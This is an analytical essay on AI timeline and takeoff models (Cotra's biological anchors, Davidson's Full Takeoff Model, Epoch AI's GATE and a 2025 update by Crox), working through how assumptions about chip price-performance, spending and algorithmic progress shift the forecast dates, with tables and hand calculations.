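| Highest possible price-performance | 10²⁴ FLOP/$ |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 years |
| Spending limit | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year |
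| Halving time of the training requirement | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit for each anchor |

The chance for each year is a weighted sum over the anchors:

P(year) = Σ weight of anchor × P(anchor's requirement in that year ≤ affordable FLOP)

With these values, the chance that somebody can afford the computation is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

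A hand calculation shows where the median comes from. Spending on the largest run reaches its limit of roughly $400 billion around 2042, and the limit rises to about $540 billion by 2052. Chips then provide 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar, so the run can use about 4 × 10³² FLOP. The middle of the requirement distribution is around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, in the medium-horizon anchor, so better algorithms have to make up the remaining two orders of magnitude.

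### Why Cotra chose 2.5 years

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett quotes Cotra's reasons for choosing a doubling time for computation per dollar between the recent trend and the older one. Computation per dollar had doubled only every three to four years between 2008 and 2018, and recent data are usually a better guide. But the older trend, a doubling every one to two years, had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change in the type of hardware. A technical adviser had also told Cotra that the improvement from Nvidia's V100 to the A100, new in 2020, fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

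In passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra describes the hardware forecasts as the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", having read none of the industry's technical forecasts and interviewed no hardware experts. Cotra considers the hardware forecasts solid only until about 2040.

Cotra also published an aggressive and a conservative version of the forecast, with medians of about 2040 and 2090. The two versions also differ in assumptions unrelated to hardware, so the fifty-year gap overstates the effect of hardware assumptions on the median. The conservative version caps improvement in price-performance at about four orders of magnitude. Chips in the hand calculation improve by just over three between 2025 and 2052, so the cap mainly affects later dates.

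The starting level mattered more. In 2022 Cotra raised the 2025 value almost tenfold, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/$. Hadshar lists three corrections behind the change: the A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100 that Cotra had used as a reference, large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these corrections raise the value by a factor of 6 to 13. The new level is close to the 4.8 × 10¹⁸ that the roadmap path gives for the average Nvidia purchase in 2025. Changing only this input in the hand calculation moves the median from 2052 to about 2045. Cotra's own median moved to 2040 that year, partly for other reasons.

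### The forecasting tournament

The largest published change of inputs came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, of whom 31 or 32 answered each question corresponding to one of Cotra's inputs. Their median forecasts implied that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years, compared with 2.5 years in Cotra's model. They also expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and that figure to double only every 8.4 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the compute needed for a task to halve every 1.6 years, but the question was about image recognition, where progress is easier than on a general task.

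Hadshar ran Cotra's model with these inputs. The most aggressive and most conservative versions correspond to a 90% confidence interval.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Tournament, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Tournament, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Tournament, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

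The median moves by about forty years, but chips account for the smaller part of that. Hadshar found that spending was the biggest single driver, and the hand calculation gives the same result. Replacing only Cotra's hardware values with the tournament's moves the median from 2052 to about 2063, while replacing only the spending values moves it to about 2073. Making both changes delays the median by more than the sum of their separate effects, because each change slows the recovery of the OOMs lost to the other.

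The tournament's numbers don't make a good forecast. The $35 million figure was too low before the year ended, since the GPT-4.5 run cost more than ten times as much. The hardware question was about the retail price of widely used processors, which leaves out bulk discounts and gains specific to machine learning. The superforecasters also didn't believe in the model. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%.

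The rerun still shows how the spreadsheet behaves. The model reaches a 50% chance in 2090 on the tournament's inputs and in 2052 on Cotra's, and in both years the largest run can use about 4 × 10³² FLOP. The computation needed is the same even though the tournament's version had almost forty more years of algorithmic progress, at a faster rate. That makes sense only if algorithmic progress had already reached its limit in both versions. Hadshar also tried a slower rate of algorithmic progress and found that it hardly changed the output.

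By the 2050s, algorithms have stopped improving for the anchors that decide the median, and spending grows only 3% a year. Hardware progress then accounts for 90% of the remaining growth in affordable compute. The table changes only the hardware halving time, from 2025 onwards, and shows the median both with algorithms at their limit and with algorithms continuing to improve at 0.12 OOM a year.

| Halving time of the compute price | Median, algorithms at their limit | Median, algorithms still improving |
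|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 2044 | 2047 |
| 2.1 years | 2048 | 2050 |
| 2.5 years (Cotra) | 2052 | 2052 |
| 3 years | 2057 | 2054 |
| 3.5 years | 2061 | 2056 |
| 4.1 years (tournament) | 2067 | 2058 |

The first column is closer to Cotra's spreadsheet. Going from the central historical rate (2.1 years) to the low one (3 years) delays its median by nine years.

Barnett expected prices to halve every three to four years or more slowly, and gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten tried a halving time of 3.5 years, along with a spending limit ten times lower, slower economic growth, faster algorithms and more weight on the lifetime anchor. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of those changes pull the date forward and others push it back, so making them all at once can hide their separate effects.

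Pessimistic assumptions about chip progress look wrong so far. A commenter replied to Barnett that the relevant price is that of computation for large training runs, and that specialised chips, better networking and shorter number formats would lower it faster than the general trend. Measurements since then fit that claim better than they fit a price halving time of 3.5 years.

### Removing hardware progress altogether

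The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model, despite its detail, depends mostly on the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the historical pattern of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, though people often use the name for falling compute prices in general. Nostalgebraist tested the argument by reducing the model's assumed hardware progress and checking the resulting probability of transformative AI by 2100.

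| Total improvement in price-performance | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 144-fold, then a further 6-fold | 52% |
| 144-fold, then a further 600-fold | 66% |
| 144-fold, then a further 60,000-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 78% |

Cotra could itemise only a 144-fold gain in hardware. Most of the remaining projected gain assumes that chip designers will find further improvements, and Nostalgebraist argued that this remainder raises the model's probability of transformative AI from about 50% to almost 80%.

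Cotra spreads the computation requirement over more than twenty OOMs, so each additional OOM of affordable computation adds roughly five or six percentage points to the probability of transformative AI by 2100, whichever input it comes from. Seven OOMs of better chips therefore add about 44 points. The median date is much more sensitive to hardware progress. If hardware stopped improving after 2025, affordable computation in the hand calculation would grow only with the economy once spending reached its limit, and it would take almost three centuries to reach 4 × 10³² FLOP.

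The model's near-term probabilities depend very little on chip progress. In Cotra's model, chips improve fourfold between 2025 and 2030. Removing that improvement would lower the chance of transformative AI by 2030 from 8% to 6–7%. Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore much stronger against the model's claims about the second half of the century than against its claims about the next decade.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered the objection in a 2026 retrospective. He says he never entirely understood it, because every forecast rests on background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth first, and a model can still be useful given those assumptions. He adds that AGI seems on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the limits of chip progress won't have mattered. This is a good reply for anyone who expects AGI within ten years, but it doesn't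 help someone who still thinks the requirement is as high as 10³⁷ FLOP, because that forecast depends on decades of cheaper chips.

### Getting the hardware right and the date wrong

Moravec forecast hardware progress well but was wrong about AI. The computing power he projected for 2010 arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a fictional Moravec defends the curve of computing power and explains why Moore's law won't break down. Yudkowsky objects instead to using the brain to estimate how much computation AI needs. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one's requirement is no guide to the other's, just as the brain's 20 watts would be a poor guide to an AI's electricity use. He also expected new methods to arrive before anyone scaled up the old ones as far as such estimates require, and noted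 that forecasters tend to put AI about thirty years away whenever they are writing.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends the model as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive, because by the time developers can afford to train a transformative model by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. Karnofsky also thinks Moravec did impressively well for someone forecasting a technology decades ahead with no roadmap. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were not arguing about how quickly the price of compute halves, and on Yudkowsky's view no halving time would have made the forecast reliable.

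By 2026 there was enough data to check the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed, and Astral Codex Ten uses Crox's figures to compare them with Epoch AI's measurements. The assumed rates had not held up, although the anchors had done well enough that using only the most plausible one barely changes the estimates. The paradigm shift that Yudkowsky expected had not come.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Observed |
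|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest run | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by the assumed algorithmic gain. Alexander judges the assumptions about spending and the price of compute to be pretty close. Longer training runs, which both models left out, are enough to explain the gap in physical computation. Algorithmic efficiency grew 200% a year, whereas Cotra had assumed about 30%.

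Repeating the earlier twelve-OOM division with one input corrected at a time shows what each correction would have been worth in 2020.

| Input corrected | Growth of effective compute | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Chips only (49% a year instead of 32%) | 4.1-fold | 2040 |
| All physical computation | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Everything | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

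Perfectly predicting algorithmic progress would have removed almost nine of the ten years of error, while perfectly predicting hardware progress would have removed two, even with the most generous estimate of recent hardware progress.

Cotra based the algorithm estimate mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the 2012 model AlexNet. The computation needed fell 44-fold, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of roughly two to three years, reasoning that a vague goal like transformative AI is harder to optimise for than a fixed benchmark. Keeping the 16-month halving time would have given a forecast of 2038, so the adjustment caused less than half of the error from algorithms. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and most of the available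 savings had already been found. Measured progress can be ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one.

By the time of the 2021 debate, a comparison of old and new chess programs had already shown that the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the target level of performance. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, used this comparison, and Astral Codex Ten reported it in 2022 as evidence about the relative importance of hardware. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have made the winner's computation more than a thousand times cheaper. Hardware therefore looks far more important for winning the 1995 championship, but software looks far more important for playing at the 2015 level, because nobody can scale the 1995 programs up that far.

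Correcting the algorithmic rate in Cotra's spreadsheet would probably not have produced 2033, however, because the spreadsheet limits algorithmic progress, unlike the division above. At threefold a year, algorithms would reach the two-OOM limit in a little over four years, and the median would stay near 2052 because further progress would depend on chips. The Open Philanthropy character in Yudkowsky's dialogue replies that the model isn't very sensitive to algorithmic progress. That seems to have been true of the spreadsheet, but only because of the limit.

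This is also why the hardware input could look decisive in 2020. The model put separate limits on spending and algorithmic progress, which left chips as the only factor still growing quickly in the years that held most of the probability. Neither limit has taken effect yet. Nostalgebraist had also noticed the weakness on the algorithm side, complaining in an aside that the forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander calls that criticism right in spirit, since a complicated model did depend on one or two loosely estimated numbers, though on a different number from the one Nostalgebraist mainly attacked.

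### A range of halving times instead of one

Cotra's model uses a wide distribution for the training requirement but a fixed halving time of 2.5 years. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argued that this makes the output overconfident, because compute prices and algorithmic efficiency should be distributions that change over time. Barnett had already made the same criticism and concluded that the model barely narrows the range of plausible dates.

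Hobbhahn's version of the model kept single values for the inputs but changed many of them. In the best guess, compute prices halve every 2.8 years, algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and a transformative model needs about a third of the brain's computation, where Cotra had assumed ten times as much. This gives a median of 2036, compared with 2032 in an aggressive version and 2041 in a more cautious one that reflects Hobbhahn's overall impression. Slower hardware progress was the only change that lengthened the timeline. It would delay Cotra's median by three years, but it would delay a 2036 forecast, when spending is still growing, by at most about half a year. In December 2023 Hobbhahn withdrew that change because the slower trend was based on 32-bit speeds and ignored low-precision arithmetic and tensor cores.

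To put a distribution on the halving time, a modeller runs the model once for each value and averages the results:

P(year) = Σ probability of halving time D × P(year, given D)

Suppose 1.7, 2.5 and 4.1 years are equally likely. The table gives estimates of the results, interpolated between the probabilities that Cotra, Hadshar and Nostalgebraist obtained. For the later dates, the estimates assume that the algorithms have reached their limit.

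| Halving time | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 9% | 61% | 78% | 2044 |
| 2.5 years | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2052 |
| 4.1 years | 7% | 40% | 72% | 2067 |
| Equal chance of each | 8% | 49% | 76% | 2051 |

The average of the three forecasts is almost the same as Cotra's original forecast, even though their medians span 23 years. Probability rises roughly in proportion to the OOMs of affordable computation, so the gain in the fast case mostly offsets the loss in the slow case. Uncertainty about the halving time also adds little to the uncertainty about the computation required, which has a standard deviation of at least three OOMs. By 2050, the amounts of affordable computation implied by the three halving times have a standard deviation of about one OOM. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total rises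 only from 3.1 to about 3.3 OOMs.

A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that adding uncertainty should raise the probability at the early end of the distribution as well as the late end. Uncertainty about chips has almost no effect by 2030, because even a halving time of 1.7 years adds only 0.3 OOM to Cotra's path over five years.

Averaging growth rates gives a better summary than averaging halving times, because computation grows with the rate. The mean of halving times of 1.7, 2.5 and 4.1 years is 2.8 years, but the mean of the corresponding growth rates is 0.124 orders of magnitude a year, which is a halving time of 2.4 years.

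Hobbhahn's criticism is much stronger for algorithmic progress than for hardware progress. In the twelve-OOM calculation, lengthening the halving time of compute prices from 1.7 to 4.1 years delays arrival from 2040 to 2044, while raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to threefold a year brings it forward from 2042 to 2033. Alexander thinks that giving these inputs distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and given very early dates more probability. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of 2026. In the spreadsheet, that analysis would also have required a distribution for the limit on algorithmic progress.

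## Changing the hardware inputs of economic takeoff models

Users of Cotra's spreadsheet who expect slower chip progress can enter a longer halving time. Davidson's FTM has no such input because it calculates hardware progress from research spending. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* lists this change as one of its two major departures from Cotra's approach. Epoch AI's GATE works similarly.

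### From research spending to better chips

Leaving out the ceiling, which shrinks the return as chips approach it, the FTM's rule for hardware is

growth of FLOP/$ = r × growth of cumulative research

Cumulative research is all the money ever spent on improving chips, and r is the return on that research, which is about 5 when fitted to past data by Davidson. In the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson puts recent growth in cumulative research at about 5% a year, so FLOP/$ grows 25% a year. Both rates are continuous, so FLOP/$ doubles every 2.8 years.

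Davidson's assumption that annual research spending grows 17% a year after investors wake up is a judgement based on past growth in hardware research, in other research fields and in American defence and space research after the Second World War. Multiplying 17% by 5 gives 85% a year, or a doubling every ten months. But that is the rate that chips approach over decades, because the rule depends on cumulative research:

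growth of cumulative research = this year's research ÷ all research so far

The table starts from 5% growth and switches annual spending to 17%, with no help from AI.

| Years after wake-up | Growth of cumulative research | Doubling time of FLOP/$ | Gain since wake-up, OOMs | Gain if spending had stayed on its old path, OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.8 years | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.4% | 1.7 years | 0.72 | 0.54 |
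| 10 | 11.8% | 1.2 years | 1.82 | 1.09 |
| 15 | 14.3% | 1.0 years | 3.25 | 1.63 |

After five years, the extra money has improved price-performance by only 0.18 OOM. Davidson found this a little slow and thought that annual spending might more than double at once before settling into steady growth. A one-off doubling would add 0.54 OOM in the first five years, three times as much as the faster growth. Davidson left this doubling out, partly because he doubted that the research sector could use so much money productively. The model also caps hardware research spending at 1% of world output. Annual spending was below $100 billion when Davidson wrote, so it had room to grow about tenfold, which takes more than thirteen years at 17% annual growth.

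The FTM includes a one-year delay between research and the resulting chips, because makers sometimes have to upgrade a factory or build a new one. The delay matters only when research speeds up, because while research grows steadily, today's chips already reflect past delays. Five years after wake-up, a second year of delay would reduce effective compute by about 0.07 OOM, or two months of growth at the 0.4 OOM a year that Davidson expects by then.

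### When AI does part of the research

The FTM also lets AI do some of the work of designing chips. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute.

Suppose AI takes over a share x of the research tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which raises research per year by a factor of 1/(1 − x). Because there can be many more AI workers than people, the automated tasks also get far more work than before. The remaining human tasks limit how much that helps. With Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck,

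1/(1 − x) ≤ increase in research per year ≤ 1/(1 − x)³

Automating 20% of the tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half of them by a factor of 2 to 8. If half were automated five years after wake-up, when FLOP/$ is growing 42% a year, its doubling time would initially fall from 20 months to somewhere between 10 months and 11 weeks. This effect would weaken as the stock of past research grows. Davidson also guesses that without more capital (laboratories and equipment), even unlimited AI workers could speed up hardware research only about a hundredfold.

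To see what these rules imply together, Davidson ran the model thousands of times with different inputs and recorded how fast each quantity doubled in the years before full automation of cognitive work. The table shows the medians.

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP/$ | Doubling time of software efficiency | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21 years |
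| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Until about five years before full automation, chips improve at close to the historical pace. Nearly all the acceleration comes in the last two or three years. A longer delay between research and chips would hold back more progress in this period, but growth is so fast that little time is lost. One year before full automation, chips gain about 1 OOM a year and software 1.5, so another year of delay would push full automation back by roughly four months.

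In John Crox's 2025 rerun of the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), the effective compute of the largest training run grows by around 10 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. About 4 of those orders of magnitude come from chips, and about three-quarters of the overall growth in capabilities comes in the year after full automation. AI's help with chip design therefore affects how far AI advances after full automation more than it affects when full automation arrives.

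### Where hardware ranks

In Davidson's one-at-a-time test of the inputs, the seven with the largest effect on takeoff speed, in order, are:

1. the training requirement for AGI;
2. the effective FLOP gap, which is how many more OOMs of effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them;
3. the parallelisation penalty, which is how much progress a doubling of research effort loses because people duplicate one another's work;
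4. the returns to software research;
5. how much easier AI research and chip research are to automate than the rest of the economy;
6. how much the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back research;
7. how far a developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished AI think for longer.

The return to hardware research is missing from the ranking, although the third, fifth and sixth inputs affect hardware research as well as software research. Chips could still be important, because the ranking is based on takeoff length, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Slower hardware progress delays both milestones, so it can move the date of full automation a lot while barely changing the time between them.

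An input can also rank low because its range is narrow. Davidson describes the evidence on past software progress as massively uncertain, while analysts can estimate hardware progress from decades of chip prices.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduced the website where anyone can run the FTM, calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer Davidson consulted warns that changing one input while the others stay at their defaults can mislead if its effect depends on the others' values. The reviewer proposed averaging the effect over many combinations of the other inputs, and testing inputs in pairs. Doing so would probably matter more for hardware than for most inputs, because the delay from slower chips depends so strongly on total growth.

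### Why the best guess and the Monte Carlo median differ

The FTM gives several dates, so a test of its hardware assumptions has to start from the right one. With Davidson's best guesses of 10³⁶ FLOP for the training requirement and 4 OOMs for the gap, full automation arrives in 2044. Letting developers make up for a smaller training run with more thinking time brings the date forward by about five years, which probably explains why Crox and others describe the model's original forecast as 2040.

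The Monte Carlo median is 2043. Each of its 10,000 runs draws every input at random, with an equal chance of drawing from between the conservative value and the best guess or from between the best guess and the aggressive value. Davidson also builds in correlations, so runs with fast growth in software spending tend to have fast growth in hardware spending too. The training requirement follows Cotra's distribution, shifted up by one OOM. The middle half of the runs spans several decades, and at least 10% of runs don't reach full automation before 2100.

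Median takeoff is about three years in the Monte Carlo runs, compared with five in the best-guess run. The procedure rejects and replaces any random draw that implies AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research. This removes many of the wide gaps and lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which shortens takeoff by about a year. The chance that research is easier to automate than other work shortens it by about another year.

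A narrower gap speeds up takeoff but delays full automation. If the compute required for full automation stays the same, a narrower gap means that AI needs more compute before it can do 20% of tasks. Useful AI then arrives later and has less time to speed up research. This is probably part of why the Monte Carlo median is later than the 2040 forecast, even though its takeoff is faster.

### Crox's update

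In 2025, Crox changed the FTM's input growth and training requirement. Together, these changes moved the model's projected date for full automation from 2040 to 2028.

| Version | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The first change matches the model to Epoch AI's measurements, in which the effective compute of the largest training run grew about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. The second change uses Crox's estimate that systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, based partly on tests in which they matched human engineers given roughly four hours. Davidson's curve spans six orders of magnitude of effective FLOP from 1% to full automation. Applying it from those systems' 10²⁷ effective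 FLOP gives Crox's requirement of 2 × 10³² for full automation, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's.

Hardware accounts for only a small part of the first change. Crox raised the growth of hardware research inputs from about 1% a year faster than the economy to 14% faster, the rate Davidson had reserved for the years after wake-up. Hardware research therefore speeds up from the start of the simulation in 2022. Based on the arithmetic in the first table, this adds about 0.26 OOM of price-performance by 2028 and 1.1 by 2034. The faster software research adds about 2.3 OOMs by 2028 and 4.6 by 2034.

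Crox also made the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run grow faster. But the model caps that share at 10%, and the original version already reached the cap around 2029, so by 2034 this change no longer adds anything. Hardware then accounts for just under a fifth of the extra effective compute and perhaps one of the roughly five years by which the date moves. In the version with both changes, hardware's 0.26 OOM accounts for about three months.

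In a separate test, Crox raised the growth of semiconductor spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year, which brought takeoff forward by about four months in the central scenario. This changes how many chips the world buys but not their price-performance. The effect is small partly because the faster growth starts only at wake-up, when just two or three years remain in Crox's version.

The hardware assumption also explains little of the difference between Crox's three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and about 2035. The scenarios differ mainly in the size of the gap, in the share of research that AI can already automate, and in how fast compute and algorithms grow. Crox replaced the research equations in these scenarios with fixed growth rates, reasoning that AI contributes little to research until about a year before full automation. In the central case, chips improve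 35% a year.

### How far the hardware return moves the date

To change hardware progress in the FTM, a user can change the return on research, the growth of research spending or both. Davidson's starting doubling time for FLOP/$ is 2.8 years, slower than the central historical rate of 2.1 years. Raising either the return to 6.6 or the growth of cumulative research to 6.6% a year matches the historical rate. The choice matters later, because if cumulative research eventually grows 17% a year, FLOP/$ grows 112% a year with the higher return and 85% with Davidson's. A modeller who thinks past researchers were more productive than Davidson estimated should change the return, and one who thinks the industry has been spending more should change the growth of research.

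The FTM's published dates allow a rough estimate of the effect. The next table compares them with the biological anchors model at three training requirements.

| Training requirement, FLOP | Effective FLOP gap, OOMs | Biological anchors | FTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Each extra OOM of requirement delays the FTM's date by about two years. The FTM's Monte Carlo runs show almost the same rate, with a median requirement 5 OOMs lower moving the median date from 2043 to 2034. In the biological anchors model, the delay per OOM is 2.3 years between the first two rows and 4 years between the last two.

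Losing an OOM of price-performance has nearly the same effect as raising the requirement by an OOM, because in both cases the largest run reaches the requirement later. Two years per OOM is probably a little low as an estimate of the delay from lost price-performance, since the gap in the table widens as the requirement rises, and a wider gap makes the date earlier.

The table below applies this rule to the historical doubling times. For the original FTM, the calculation assumes that research grows 5% a year from 2022 until wake-up in 2036, which is close to the Monte Carlo median, and then follows the path in the first table for five years. For Crox's version, it assumes that research speeds up in 2022 and effective compute grows twelvefold a year until 2028. The last column repeats the shift in Cotra's model for the case where algorithms have reached their limit.

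| Doubling time of FLOP/$ at the start | Return r | Original FTM | Crox's version | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 8.2 | 1.4 years earlier | 3 months earlier | 4 years earlier |
| 2.1 years | 6.6 | – | – | – |
| 2.5 years | 5.5 | 0.9 years later | 2 months later | 4 years later |
| 3 years | 4.6 | 1.8 years later | 4 months later | 9 years later |

The same change in chip progress moves the FTM's date much less than Cotra's. Cotra's median falls in a period when hardware supplies nearly all the growth, while in the FTM software research and spending keep growing as well. Crox's version also leaves very little time for a difference in chip progress to accumulate. These estimates don't account for slower chips reducing the compute available to run AI researchers, which would make the delays somewhat longer.

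### GATE: chips as an investment decision

In the FTM, investment speeds up once automation reaches a fixed level, whatever returns investors might expect. In *GATE*, a planner who knows the whole future chooses how much of the economy's output to spend on chips, hardware research, software research and everything else to maximize total consumption over time. The growth rate of hardware research is therefore a result of the model.

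Hardware efficiency H is the computation that a dollar of chips performs each year. The starting point is an H100 at $30,000, which gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. Efficiency then grows according to

growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (hardware research spending)^λ × ceiling term

θ sets the overall productivity of research. A positive φ means that improvements get harder to find as chips get better, and a λ below 1 means that doubling the research budget less than doubles the rate of progress. The ceiling term shrinks from 1 to 0 as chips approach their limit. When λ is 1 and the ceiling is far off, this is the FTM's rule in another form, with a return of 1/φ, so a φ of 0.2 corresponds to Davidson's return of 5.

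Better chips help only those who buy new ones, whereas better algorithms speed up every chip already installed. GATE keeps track of this difference. The stock of compute Q changes by

change in Q = new compute bought − 30% of Q

with the 30% covering breakdowns and obsolescence. If the chips on sale suddenly became twice as efficient, the stock would take time to catch up. When the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, it gains half the benefit in about seven months. If spending is flat and growth comes only from chips that improve 39% a year, it takes about thirteen. A modeller who applies new price-performance to all of a developer's compute at once will date the milestone slightly too early.

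GATE also makes fast expansion expensive, because factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and depend on specialised equipment. If u is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, then the price of each dollar's worth of compute rises to

((1 + a × u)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × u) dollars

where a and χ set how steeply costs rise, and χ is above 2. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1 and χ is 3. Adding as much compute in a year as already exists then costs $2.33 for each dollar's worth.

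The penalty in this formula depends on how much computation buyers add, not how many chips. With the same illustrative values, doubling chip efficiency while holding spending fixed adds only 47% more new compute in the first year, because the larger addition incurs a larger penalty. That seems too pessimistic for improvements in design, since a better chip that needs the same silicon, packaging and memory as the old one shouldn't strain the supply chain any further. The assumption is more reasonable for gains that come from putting more silicon into each package, as much of Nvidia's recent progress has. GATE will therefore understate the effect of better chip design unless the user also weakens the adjustment costs.

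Epoch AI's interactive version lets users change the productivity of research, the limit on hardware efficiency and the adjustment costs. The planner responds to each change. If hardware research becomes less productive, the planner can spend more on software research or buy more chips, so a pessimistic hardware setting usually changes the date less than it would with fixed budgets. An optional setting makes the planner ignore part of research's benefit to the rest of society, which reduces spending on hardware research. Another makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation needs, which tends to reduce overall investment.

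GATE models AI's help with chip design more simply than the FTM does. Research depends on total spending, without counting human and AI researchers separately, so AI speeds up chip progress mainly by making the economy richer. In a review published by Epoch AI, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found it unclear how GATE accounts for AI systems becoming faster and more capable. The 95th-percentile scenario on the website was also much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median forecast.

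### Objections to the hardware assumptions

Both models multiply hardware by software, so a tenfold gain in either is worth the same at any scale. Davidson's reviewer considered this one of the model's most serious problems, citing the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM in larger training runs. The reviewer calculated that a transformer run of size C is worth about as much as an LSTM run of size C^1.18, where C is a multiple of the compute at which the two perform equally. Scaling from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would then make the switch to transformers about 150 times more valuable than a fixed multiplier implies, and three such advances would together be worth several million times more.

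If the reviewer is right, the FTM understates the value of cheap chips. Each OOM of physical computation would add 1.18 OOMs of effective compute after one such advance and 1.6 after three, so the same hardware slowdown would reduce effective compute by more than the tables imply. Crox raised the same possibility, but also noted that some algorithmic improvements for one family of models don't carry over to larger ones, which would have the opposite effect.

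Another objection is that chip progress can't accelerate as quickly as the FTM allows. The reviewer pointed out that the kind of growth the model produces near full automation requires the delay between an invention and its use to shrink towards zero. That looks unlikely for chips. Blackwell took about 21 months to go from announcement to typical purchase, and its design began earlier.

Davidson replies in part that chip production and AI research don't deal directly with customers, so regulation and public distrust should slow them less than other uses of AI. Davidson also expects AI to raise the output of existing factories and speed up the building of new ones. These arguments reasonably support a shorter delay, but not one of a few weeks, and Davidson concedes that physical experiments might hold back hardware research. The FTM's forecast of a 0.3-year doubling time just before full automation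 is therefore hard to defend, but correcting it would move the date by only months, for the reasons given above.

The timing of wake-up also depends on the size of the gap, because the FTM's code uses the gap to set the compute needed for early automation. AI that can do 5% of tasks needs less compute than AI that can do 20%, and the difference in OOMs is 2.5/7 of the gap. That difference is 1.4 OOMs for a gap of 4 OOMs and 2.5 OOMs for a gap of 7.

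Raising the compute needed for the hardest tasks to a thousand times what Davidson assumed, while leaving the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, therefore brings wake-up forward by about two and a half years. Hardware research then speeds up earlier too, so a more pessimistic assumption about the hardest tasks makes the hardware forecast more optimistic. This may be defensible, because if tasks vary widely in difficulty above the 20% level, they probably do below it as well. Still, anyone who changes the gap should check the wake-up year before drawing conclusions about hardware.

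The reviewer also complained that nobody had tested the model against the past and suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade. The years since 2022 provide a partial test. The FTM projected that price-performance would grow about 28% a year before wake-up, compared with 39% in the central historical estimate. The hardware equation's error was 0.04 OOM a year, and the software equation's was almost ten times as large.

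## Changing the compute path in the models of 2025 and 2026

The FTM and GATE calculate how fast chips will improve. The main forecasting models since late 2025 instead take a compute path as input (the total computation a leading developer will have in each year) and calculate how much progress AI research makes with it.

A modeller might lower the compute path because chips could improve more slowly, investors could lose patience, data centres could open late or governments could limit training. To isolate the effect of chips, the tests below keep spending unchanged and reuse the slowdown from the hand calculations, 0.057 OOM a year.

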